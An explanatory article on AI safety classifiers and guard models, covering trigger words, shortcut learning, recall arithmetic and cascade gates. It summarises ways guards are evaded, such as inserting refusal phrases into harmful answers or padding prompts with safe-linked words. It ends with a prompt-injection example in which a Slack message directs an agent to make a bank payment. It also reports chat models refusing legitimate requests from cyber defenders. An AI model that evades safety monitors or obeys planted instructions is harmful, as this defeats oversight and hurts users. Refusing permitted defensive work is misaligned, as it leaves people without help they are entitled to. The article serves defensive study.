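# Safety classifiers that do not depend on trigger words or characters

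## What a trigger is and how coverage is measured

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI language model and decides whether to let it through. Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but people regularly find ways around that training, so companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and similar services use classifiers as a second layer of protection. When the classifier flags a text, the service can block it, cut off an answer partway, or pass the case to a larger model or a human reviewer.

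Many safety classifiers react at least partly to a trigger, which is a surface feature such as a word, a phrase, a kind of character, a topic label or a position in the text. Ideally, they would judge the text by its meaning. Triggers are easy to detect and often indicate the correct verdict, but a classifier that relies on them can miss harmful content that lacks the expected feature and block harmless content that happens to have it.

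### Prompts, answers and half-written answers

A service can check the user's prompt, the finished answer, or the answer while the model is still writing it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats the first two as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and models mostly supply them. The same prompt can lead to a refusal or to dangerous instructions, so a classifier cannot tell from the prompt alone whether the answer is safe.

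A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. An early example is Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. It gives its verdict as a single token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one), either "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" can be used as a score, and an operator can choose the threshold above which text is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more text, both harmful and harmless.

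Checking a finished answer works for an audit but not for a chat window, where the user reads each line as the model produces it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that scores the answer token by token. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built a similar guard at the start-up Astroware AI. They name two mistakes that only a streaming guard can make, which are stopping an answer that would have turned out harmless and stopping a harmful one after the user has read the harmful part. The opening words of a chemistry answer could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure, and at some point the guard has to decide whether to stop it. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking whole sentences and showing each one only after it passes, because verdicts on single tokens are unstable and produce frequent false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues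 (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt and so has a better chance of catching harmful answers that look innocent on their own.

All of these guards are separate models, which adds to the cost of running the system. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a guard as capable as the model it watches could double the bill. An activation probe avoids most of that expense. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that computes a verdict from these numbers, which the model has already produced. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight fixed during training, adds up the products, averages over the tokens and compares the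 result with a threshold. According to *PGuard* (2026), a badly placed synchronisation step between a guard and the serving software can still stall whole batches of requests, and this can add far more delay than the guard's own computation.

### Two ways of depending on a trigger

A trigger can enter at two points, one of which is the verdict itself. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) wrongly flagged harmless prompts for words such as "charge" or "punish", which the writers meant figuratively. Lenin and colleagues describe guards flagging "crack" where it meant a pastry, and "kill the lights". False alarms like these are easier to notice because the affected users may complain. A guard that relies on words will presumably also pass harmful text that avoids them, and nobody reports those misses.

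The other point is the decision whether to run the classifier. A good guard model takes a lot of compute, so some services put a gate in front of it, a lighter check that passes on only the items that look relevant. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content related to biology and self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. Two or more classifiers run in sequence are called a cascade. Even a reasoning model that judges meaning very well can't catch a harmful item that the gate didn't pass on.

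A classifier whose verdict depends on a trigger needs retraining or replacing. If the gate is at fault instead, a better classifier behind it won't help, and the service has to improve or remove the gate.

Some papers use "trigger" in an unrelated sense. In *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the first few tokens of a model's refusal "safety trigger tokens". They put 50 harmful queries to a chat version of Llama 2, and all of the refusals began with "I", 96% of them with "I cannot fulfill". Their defence makes the model start its answer with such a token, which tends to produce a refusal if the request is harmful. The term therefore describes what the protected model writes and has no bearing on what a classifier reads.

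### Shortcut learning

A classifier trained on thousands of carefully labelled examples can still end up relying on a word, partly because of how it is trained. OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier never receives the written safety policy. It receives labelled examples, and training fits a rule to whatever the unsafe ones have in common.

The general problem is called shortcut learning, a term older than guard models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that failed to recognise cows on a beach because the cows in its training pictures stood on grass and it had learned to rely on the grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly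 badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy case that shows why ordinary testing does not catch a network's reliance on the wrong feature. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between shape and position. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all give the right answer on the original pictures, so no test from the same source can show which of them the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues think more data of the same kind would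 not solve the problem either, because very large datasets usually contain systematic biases too.

For a safety classifier, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make content harmful or harmless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes generating pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar sentence structure, so that the guard would not learn to associate a verb like "make" with harm. Its example pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, which a classifier could still tell apart by the noun alone. The developers also generated prompts from lists of keywords for each category of harm. This widens the vocabulary, but it could also tie the label to those keywords unless harmless prompts contain them about as often.

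Lenin and colleagues found that their guard had learned a shortcut that involves no particular word. It judged the prompt and ignored the answer, which worked well on their first training set because 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. When they tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 answers built around its errors and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Its mean F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 on six benchmarks. The improvement deserves the usual caution because the company is reporting on its own product, but the shortcut is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the product.

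### Recall, false alarms and coverage

A classifier's performance on a set of texts is measured by two rates. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and the remainder is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. Labelling mistakes also affect both rates. *GLiGuard* describes a notable portion of its guard's false positives as defensible, because some alarming prompts were labelled safe in the benchmark.

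When harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of a classifier's flags wrong. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and that a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the other 9,999,900 produce about 10,000 false alarms (0.001 × 9,999,900), or about 100 for each harmful request. Even if the classifier catches every harmful request, only about 1% of its flags are correct. PolyGuard-8B misses about 9% of harmful prompts and flags about 9% of harmless ones. At its false positive rate, there would be more than 9,000 false alarms per harmful request, though the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark may well be harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

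In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects intruders in computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate is its limiting factor. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates without considering how rare its target is. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead for the same reason. In the example above, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns that accuracy can stay high despite many missed risks when most records are harmless.

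Recall is always measured on a particular collection of texts. Coverage is the share of harmful content, in all the forms it can take, that a classifier both examines and flags. Nobody can collect all those forms, so researchers can't measure coverage directly. They can instead rewrite the harmful texts in other forms and measure how much recall changes, and it changes a lot.

In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of instructions planted in the data that an AI agent reads. The false alarm rates were 9% and 10%, respectively. The 54% is rough because AgentDojo contributed only 35 attacks, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Detection rates can also vary by language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) covers 669,280 prompts that ask for misinformation, and one guard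 model flagged fewer than 10% of those in Igbo, while its rates in other languages often exceeded 30–50%. A safety policy that says little about misinformation may partly explain the low rates overall, but not the difference between languages.

Form can be as simple as length. Lenin and colleagues noticed that a streaming guard that waits for a long run of high scores can do well on benchmarks but cannot flag a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Few test sets contain many such answers, so missing them barely lowers the average score.

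False positive rates shift in the same way. In one experiment, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set the threshold of a linear probe on harmless prompts full of alarming words. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), while the protected models themselves refused 4% of them.

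### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade may block a request only if both the gate and the second classifier flag it. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, a gate with a recall of 0.95 passes 950 to the second classifier, and the other 50 are never blocked. If the second classifier flags 98% of the 950, the cascade blocks 931.

**Overall recall = gate recall × second stage's recall on what it receives = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931**

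The 0.98 must be measured on harmful items that the gate passed to the second stage, because those may be easier or harder than harmful items in general. The cascade's recall also can't exceed the gate's, so even a perfect second stage would leave it at 0.95. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports an example from outside AI safety, detecting overlays on web pages, in which halving the traffic to the second stage made the gate miss roughly a third of the true cases. The paper recommends running the larger model on everything when a miss would do serious damage.

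The gate runs on every item, and the second stage runs only on the items that the gate escalates. The average compute per item is therefore the gate's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of items escalated.

**Cost per item = gate's cost + escalated share × second stage's cost**

*CascadeFilter* (2026) extends the same calculation to three stages. If the gate uses a third as much compute as the second stage and escalates 10% of traffic, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The gate then accounts for 77% of the total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report for one of Anthropic's systems. Because harmful requests are rare, nearly all of the escalated 10% will be false alarms. A gate that escalates more traffic produces more false alarms but misses fewer harmful requests. *Do You Really Need a GPU to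 Guard Your LLM?* (2025) works out this trade-off for a cascade that escalates only the uncertain cases.

The second stage mainly removes the first stage's false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of items are real problems. With a first stage that has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, only 14% of flags are correct. Adding a second stage with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.1 raises that to 57%, but lowers overall recall to 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The calculation assumes that the two stages make errors independently. Two stages from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, in which case the second mostly repeats the first's errors.

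*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) also describes a screening cascade, in which the second stage checks the items that the first stage cleared, and an item is flagged if either stage flags it. Recall goes up because the second stage can catch harmful items that the first missed. But the first stage clears most traffic, so the second has to run on most traffic and most of the saving is lost. According to the paper, an earlier implementation had combined the detections of a screening cascade with the lower computation of a confirming one, although no single system provides both. Kramár and colleagues mix the two approaches by setting two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe clears items with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the ones in between to a language model. Overall recall is then the share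 of harmful items that the probe flags, plus the share it sends to the language model times the language model's recall on those.

### Why an average gate recall tells so little

The 0.95 in the example is an average over a test set, and people trying to get past a gate do not draw their requests from it. Suppose a gate escalates every harmful request in the wording it was built for and none in any other wording. If 5% of the harmful requests in the test set use other wording, the gate's measured recall is 0.95. Users who notice the gap can switch to other wording, and the gate will then miss all of their harmful requests.

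| Harmful requests in other wording | Gate recall | Overall recall, second stage at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.931 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Neither classifier changes between the rows. Real gates are less extreme, but *Escalate or Close* (2026) reports a similar effect for malicious web requests. The experimenters kept one family of attacks out of the training data: path traversal, in which a request tries to access files outside the folder a website is meant to share. A capable model running alone escalated 99% of these requests. With a low-compute gate that forwarded only the top-ranked 20% of traffic, the cascade escalated 79% when the gate was ModernBERT, a small language model, and 19% when it was an n-gram model, which uses short runs of text. The 79% and 19% figures come from a single training run, so the exact values could shift.

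A rule-based gate with no attacks in its training data did better. Its cascade escalated at least 89% of every family held out in this way, but only 73% of a set of recent exploits and 29% of authentication bypasses. The rules gave 80% of those bypasses a score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic.

*Escalate or Close* estimates that running the capable model on ten million short requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. Forwarding only a fifth of them would reduce that to roughly $19,000, plus the cost of the gate. Someone might reasonably accept the gate's misses for that saving. To judge what they are accepting, they need the gate's recall on the wording it handles worst, among those people can easily choose, rather than its average recall.

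The same questions therefore apply to any safety classifier, whether it guards a chatbot or an agent. Which features affect its verdict or the decision to run it? Which harmful content lacks those features and gets through? How much more computing would wider coverage require, and how many more false alarms would it cause? It also matters who measured the coverage, on which texts, and whether the testers could change their wording after seeing what the classifier caught.

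## Chat guards that learned words instead of harm

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words and phrases that a program looks for in every text. It takes very little computation, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. But because every entry is a trigger, the list flags harmless text that contains a listed word and misses harmful text that is worded differently. Adding entries, like lowering a classifier's threshold, catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

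Even a careful word list needs fixes. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used 11 words common in hacking, such as "exploit", "crack" and "shell", to find prompts that mention attacks. A plain search would also find "shell" inside "PowerShell", a standard tool for administering Windows computers, so they matched whole words only and blanked out "PowerShell" before searching. The list would still match a harmless question about how to crack an egg.

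They used a second list, of phrases typical of refusals, to count how often AI models had declined to help. Three of the authors also judged 200 of the answers by hand. The list marked 50% of these as refusals, while the authors marked 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80%. These figures imply that about 35 of the list's 100 flags were wrong and that it missed about 5 of the 70 real refusals. One likely reason for the wrong flags is that the list includes warnings like "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could contain.

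### Questions and commands

A guard model contains no such list, but it can learn something similar in training. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for this in guards that classify prompts. They focused on WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data, WildGuardMix, is public. Much of that data is synthetic, and text that a model writes on request tends to repeat a few patterns.

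To find the words tied to each label, they computed a score called local mutual information (LMI) for every word with the labels "safe" and "harmful":

**LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log( p(label | word) / p(label) )**

The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together. The logarithm measures how much more likely the label becomes once the word is present. Suppose half the words in the training data come from harmful prompts. A rare slur that makes up 0.01% of the words and occurs only in harmful prompts scores 0.0001 × log 2, or about 0.00007. A common word that makes up 2% of the words, with three quarters of its uses in harmful prompts, scores 0.015 × log 1.5, or about 0.006, which is nearly 90 times as much.

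The top of each list is therefore mostly everyday words. Punctuation and words typical of questions scored highest for the safe label, while verbs like "write", "create" and "generate" scored high for the harmful one. In WildGuardMix, the safe prompts are typically questions and the harmful ones commands. A guard can classify many of these prompts correctly by telling questions from commands, even though grammar doesn't make a request harmful.

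Tasawong and colleagues then ran two tests with the 100 highest-scoring words for each label. In the first, they combined words linked to the harmful label into meaningless prompts, which a guard should pass. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard flagged a prompt more often the more of these words it contained, and random words did not have the same effect. In the second, they added up to 100 words linked to the safe label to each of 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. WildGuard passed 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard passed 135. Their recall on OR-Bench implies that they would have missed about 5 and 40 without the added words, so the words lowered recall by roughly 2 percentage points for WildGuard and 14 for NemoGuard.

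Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that piling up words this way may change what a prompt means. A person might well find so many words from harmful prompts suspicious too.

Tasawong and colleagues also compared six guards on six benchmarks. WildGuard's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, was 92.6% on its own test set but 39.9% on OR-Bench, while its recall rose from 85.1% to 99.2%. The researchers attribute the loss of precision to vocabulary. In the training data, 33.0% of the words in safe prompts are safe-linked and 16.5% are harmful-linked, but in most of the benchmarks, safe prompts contain more harmful-linked words than safe-linked ones.

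| Benchmark | Safe-linked words in safe prompts | Harmful-linked words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision | WildGuard's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest (its own test set) | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
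| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

XSTest fits this explanation well, because its safe prompts resemble the training data and WildGuard raised hardly any false alarms on them. The other rows fit less well, since the safe prompts in WildGuardTest and OR-Bench have almost the same mix of words, yet precision differs by more than 50 points. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, and the safe prompts from OR-Bench came from a subset selected for difficulty. None of the other five guards scored above 72.5% on OR-Bench.

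XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard relies on more than keywords. In XSTest's harmful prompts, 36.2% of the words are safe-linked and only 13.5% are harmful-linked. A guard that mostly counted such words would have missed nearly all of these prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. Keyword bias seems real, but it probably explains only part of the drop.

Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining. They ran WildGuard a second time on each prompt with the words in random order, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. They then subtracted a portion of that score from the original one. At full strength, discounting words linked to harmful verdicts raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Discounting words linked to safe verdicts raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. Moving the threshold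 would have a broadly similar effect without a second run of the guard. The keywords had led to correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and the subtraction removes some of both.

### Defenders who use attackers' words

A chat model may refuse a request because of the words it contains, even with no guard involved. Campbell and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, measured such refusals by the models themselves, not by a separate classifier. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders with a legitimate reason to ask.

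The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The paper's 12.2% includes deflections and answers too vague to use, though a summary on Scale's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes them all as outright refusals.

The models refused system hardening (securing a computer's configuration) most often, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3% and vulnerability assessment at 22.7%. They never refused log analysis, a task that rarely involves the language of attacks. They refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of the 11 attack words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

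Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The model refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the first group without the mention, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The model refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both an attack word and a mention of authorisation, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten of them.

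The comparison between prompts with and without attack words is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but they are different prompts from different moments in the competition, and the ones with attack words may have asked for riskier things. Its only results from rewriting prompts come from removing mentions of authorisation while keeping the attack words. The phrase list used to detect refusals also overcounts them, perhaps most for tasks like malware analysis, where a helpful answer is likely to mention malicious software.

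Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, and doubt that simple word matching explains the refusals. They trained small classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and measured each one's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Chance gives 0.5. A classifier that used only attack words and mentions of authorisation reached 0.572, while one that used embeddings, numerical summaries of the whole prompt's meaning, reached 0.827.

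That seems plausible, but keywords scored low partly because they are rare. The refusal rates imply that about 5% of the prompts contained an attack word, and that these prompts account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. A word list can't predict the refusal of a prompt that contains none of its words, however strongly those words affect the models when they appear.

### Refusals as a sign of safety

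A guard that judges answers can pick up a different shortcut. When a model turns down a harmful request, the refusal is harmless, so a refusal is good evidence that an answer is safe. But an answer can also contain a refusal and still go on to give harmful instructions. Feng and colleagues checked how often guards encounter such answers in training. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts:

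| | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Compliance | 2,294 | 8,341 |

All 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful". A rule that calls every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would label 89% of these answers correctly without considering what they contain. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Of GR-Train's 19,750 refusals, 114 are labeled "harmful", and the same rule would correctly label 93% of its answers to harmful prompts. This pattern probably arises because developers often get harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without that training.

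To find out whether guards rely on this rule, Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal phrase into harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three phrases and measured what they call the detection failure rate:

**Failure rate = harmful answers that the guard flagged originally but passed with at least one of the three phrases ÷ all harmful answers**

The denominator includes answers the guard had missed from the start, so the failure rate can't exceed the guard's original recall. They repeated the test with three control phrases that express no refusal, one of them an unrelated fact.

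The refusal phrases flipped WildGuard's verdict on 37.72% of the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest, and the control phrases on 0.71%. WildGuard had flagged only 67.38% of the answers to begin with, so it lost more than half of its correct flags. Fewer than 30% of the harmful answers would be caught by WildGuard whichever of the phrases they contained. These are the results for all nine guards, with the phrase at the start of the answer:

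| Guard | Original recall | Failure rate, refusal phrases | Failure rate, control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
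| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The two Nemotron guards learned from Aegis2, a dataset from NVIDIA, or from data derived from it. Their failure rates of about 5% are close to the rates for control phrases, so the refusals themselves had little effect. The 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard do nearly as well in this table, but Llama Guard 3's results depend heavily on the test. When the phrase came at the end of answers from Aegis2's test set, the failure rate was 23.86% for the 8B version and 39.09% for the 1B version. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average.

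WildGuard's shortcut seems to depend on how clearly the text expresses a refusal, not on a single word. A complete refusal sentence changed its verdict for 21.35% of the harmful answers and a partial refusal for 4.63%, while a fragment that expressed no refusal never changed it. Better language understanding would not necessarily remove this shortcut, because a guard can recognise a refusal correctly and still misclassify the rest of the answer.

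Five of the guards also label whether an answer is a refusal. When a phrase flipped WildGuard's verdict on harm, it also changed this second label from compliance to refusal in 61.6% of cases. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the share was only 18.6%. Many harm verdicts therefore flipped without that change.

Increasing the number of phrases from three to six raised GuardReasoner 1B's failure rate from 21.71% to 28.11% but hardly changed WildGuard's, so the results with three phrases are not a worst case.

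### Switching off the parts behind the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also developed a repair that removes some of a guard's components and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which process each token separately. The repair gives every head and neuron a switch and learns which to turn off.

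During this training, the guard runs in two complementary versions. One uses only the components that will stay, and should reproduce the original guard's correct verdicts. The other uses only the components that will go, together with the parts of the model that have no switches, and should reproduce the wrong verdicts that refusal phrases cause. The training objective combines both goals with a penalty on the number of components removed:

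**Loss = 10 × error of the kept version on correct verdicts + 1 × error of the removed version on shortcut verdicts + 10 × share of components removed**

This moves the components responsible for the shortcut into the group to be removed. For most guards, the researchers trained on 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had flipped the verdict, plus 150 ordinary answers, half of them genuine refusals. Training takes a few hours on one graphics processor. They then set the weights of the unwanted components to zero, so the repaired guard needs no more computation to run than before.

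They applied the repair to seven guards and left out the two Nemotron ones, which hardly needed it. Removing between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components lowered the mean failure rate on WildGuardTest from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, but GuardReasoner 1B still failed on 11.70% of harmful answers. The training cases all had the phrase at the start of the answer, but the average failure rate also fell for phrases in the middle and at the end. On the BeaverTails dataset, which played no part in the repair, it fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. These results suggest that the repair did more than make the guards ignore three sentences in one position.

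Removing the right mix of components matters. Removing only neurons from WildGuard cut the failure rate to zero, but recall also fell from 67.38% to 30.14%. Much of that improvement is illusory, because the guard raised fewer flags and so had fewer to lose. Removing only attention heads preserved recall but left the failure rate at 16.01%.

The repair also seems to make the guards flag more harmless text. Mean F1 on WildGuardTest barely changed, from 75.26 to 74.96, but mean recall rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, so precision must have fallen. The mean false positive rate, estimated from the published scores, rose from about 3.7% to 5.8%. For Llama Guard 3 1B it roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.9%.

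Some of the guards therefore became more likely to flag any answer, which alone would make their verdicts harder to flip. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because WildGuard's false positive rate rose only from about 2% to 3% while its failure rate fell by a factor of 13. Comparing these guards with the original ones set to a lower threshold would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the shortcut.

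### How label balance makes and breaks shortcuts

The low failure rates of the Nemotron guards suggest that better training data could prevent the problem. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built the dataset, which has 34,248 samples, including 17,368 that pair a prompt with an answer. Most of the answers came from Mistral 7B, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests. Refusals were therefore scarce, so the team had another model, Gemma 2 27B, write 5,200 safe answers to harmful prompts. Some of these refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences, or steer the conversation towards a safer topic.

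At least three human annotators judged each sample as a whole. If they found a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on whether the answer itself was harmful, because the answer to an unsafe prompt might be a safe refusal.

Feng and colleagues think the variety of safe answers explains why the Nemotron guards rely less on refusals. If "safe" covers many kinds of answer, a refusal is a less obvious sign of safety. But Aegis2 also labels its refusals as safe, so it does not deliberately include the missing counterexamples, which are harmful answers that contain a refusal. The guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A firmer test would train the same model on WildGuardMix with and without such counterexamples and compare the failure rates.

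Training on Aegis2 did not protect guards against every shortcut, because variety in its answers does not remove patterns in its prompts. NemoGuard was also trained on Aegis2, and it still passed 135 harmful prompts after Tasawong and colleagues added words associated with safety.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of how models learn shortcuts during training. They trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, to refuse harmful requests. Their results therefore concern refusals by chat models and apply to guards only by analogy.

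Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In roughly the first 40 steps, the model's score rose quickly, and its safety came to depend on the template (the fixed markers and instructions around the user's message). Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence weakened, but the model refused more and more harmless requests. They interpret this as the model shifting its reliance from the template to sensitive words. After about 100 steps, the scores were close to their maximum and the model learned very little more.

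Learning stops because the method only compares answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage as follows, where the small constant prevents division by zero:

**Advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores + small constant)**

If every answer in the group gets full marks, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that refuses whenever a certain word appears can get full marks on harmful prompts, and from then on training on those prompts does not teach it to consider what the user wants.

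Liu and colleagues illustrate why the shortcut wins with a simplified model that predicts the right response from two features:

**Prediction = a × intent + b × shortcut**

Each update to a weight is proportional to the prediction error times the feature. Intent takes many forms, so the updates to its weight *a* are noisy, whereas the shortcut looks nearly the same in every harmful prompt, so its weight *b* gets consistent updates and adjusts first. If the right response is almost always the same standard refusal, *b* alone can bring the error close to zero, and the updates to *a* then shrink toward zero too. This does not happen with mathematics problems, because their answers vary and no constant feature can predict them all. The argument is an illustration, not a proof, and depends on the assumption that the shortcut is the steadier feature.

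Balanced labels prevent the shortcut from fitting all the training data. If the data also includes harmless requests that contain the same sensitive words and should get a helpful answer, the same value of the shortcut goes with two different responses. *b* can't fit both, so some error remains and *a* continues to learn. A guard trained on WildGuardMix can treat all 10,651 refusals as unharmful without making an error, so those examples don't train it to check the rest of the answer. Adding harmful answers that contain refusals would. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that defences for AI agents pick up marker words from their training attacks in much the same way.

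Liu and colleagues put the idea into practice by hiding each word of a harmful prompt in turn and measuring how much the probability of a refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request around the most influential words. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they added 220 such requests to 400 harmful prompts. They also trained the model to respond the same way when the template was hidden. The average false refusal rate on three benchmarks fell from 74.33% to 31.00%. With the template training alone, it was still 70.00%, so nearly all the improvement came from the harmless requests.

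The model also resisted slightly fewer harmful prompts, 97.07% instead of 99.91%. The drop was larger in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from written examples. There, adding the harmless requests reduced false refusals from 48.67% to 28.00%, but the share of harmful prompts resisted fell from 90.20% to 85.86%. Requests built around randomly chosen words reduced false refusals to 35.33%, so much of the benefit comes from including any harmless examples. They also lowered resistance to harmful prompts to 80.22%, which suggests that choosing the words carefully mainly reduces this loss of resistance.

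The most direct test of reliance on words used 150 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one that contained the same sensitive vocabulary. After standard training, the model resisted 98.67% of the harmful prompts and refused 94.67% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. With the balanced data and template training, it resisted 98.00% of the harmful prompts and refused 32.67% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts in this test came from the same procedure as those in training, which could make the result look better than it should, but the false refusal rate on the three separate benchmarks was about the same.

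## Agent defences that learned the marks of known attacks

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, search files or transfer money. The model writes a tool call, a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then chooses its next step. Much of that text comes from strangers, who can try to give the agent orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In an example from *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a user asks an agent to answer unread Slack messages, and one of them tells the agent to make a bank payment to the sender. Documents, web pages, tickets and logs can also hide such instructions, according to *NetInjectBench* (2026).

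The user is the victim of these attacks, so training a model to refuse harmful requests from users helps only a little. The planted text may not look harmful. "Pay this bill" is an ordinary instruction from the user but an attack in a stranger's email, so a defence has to take into account where an instruction came from and what the user wanted. An attack can also do more harm than in a chat, because the agent can act on the instruction before anyone reads it. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, ranked the hijacking of an agent's goal first in its December 2025 list for agents.

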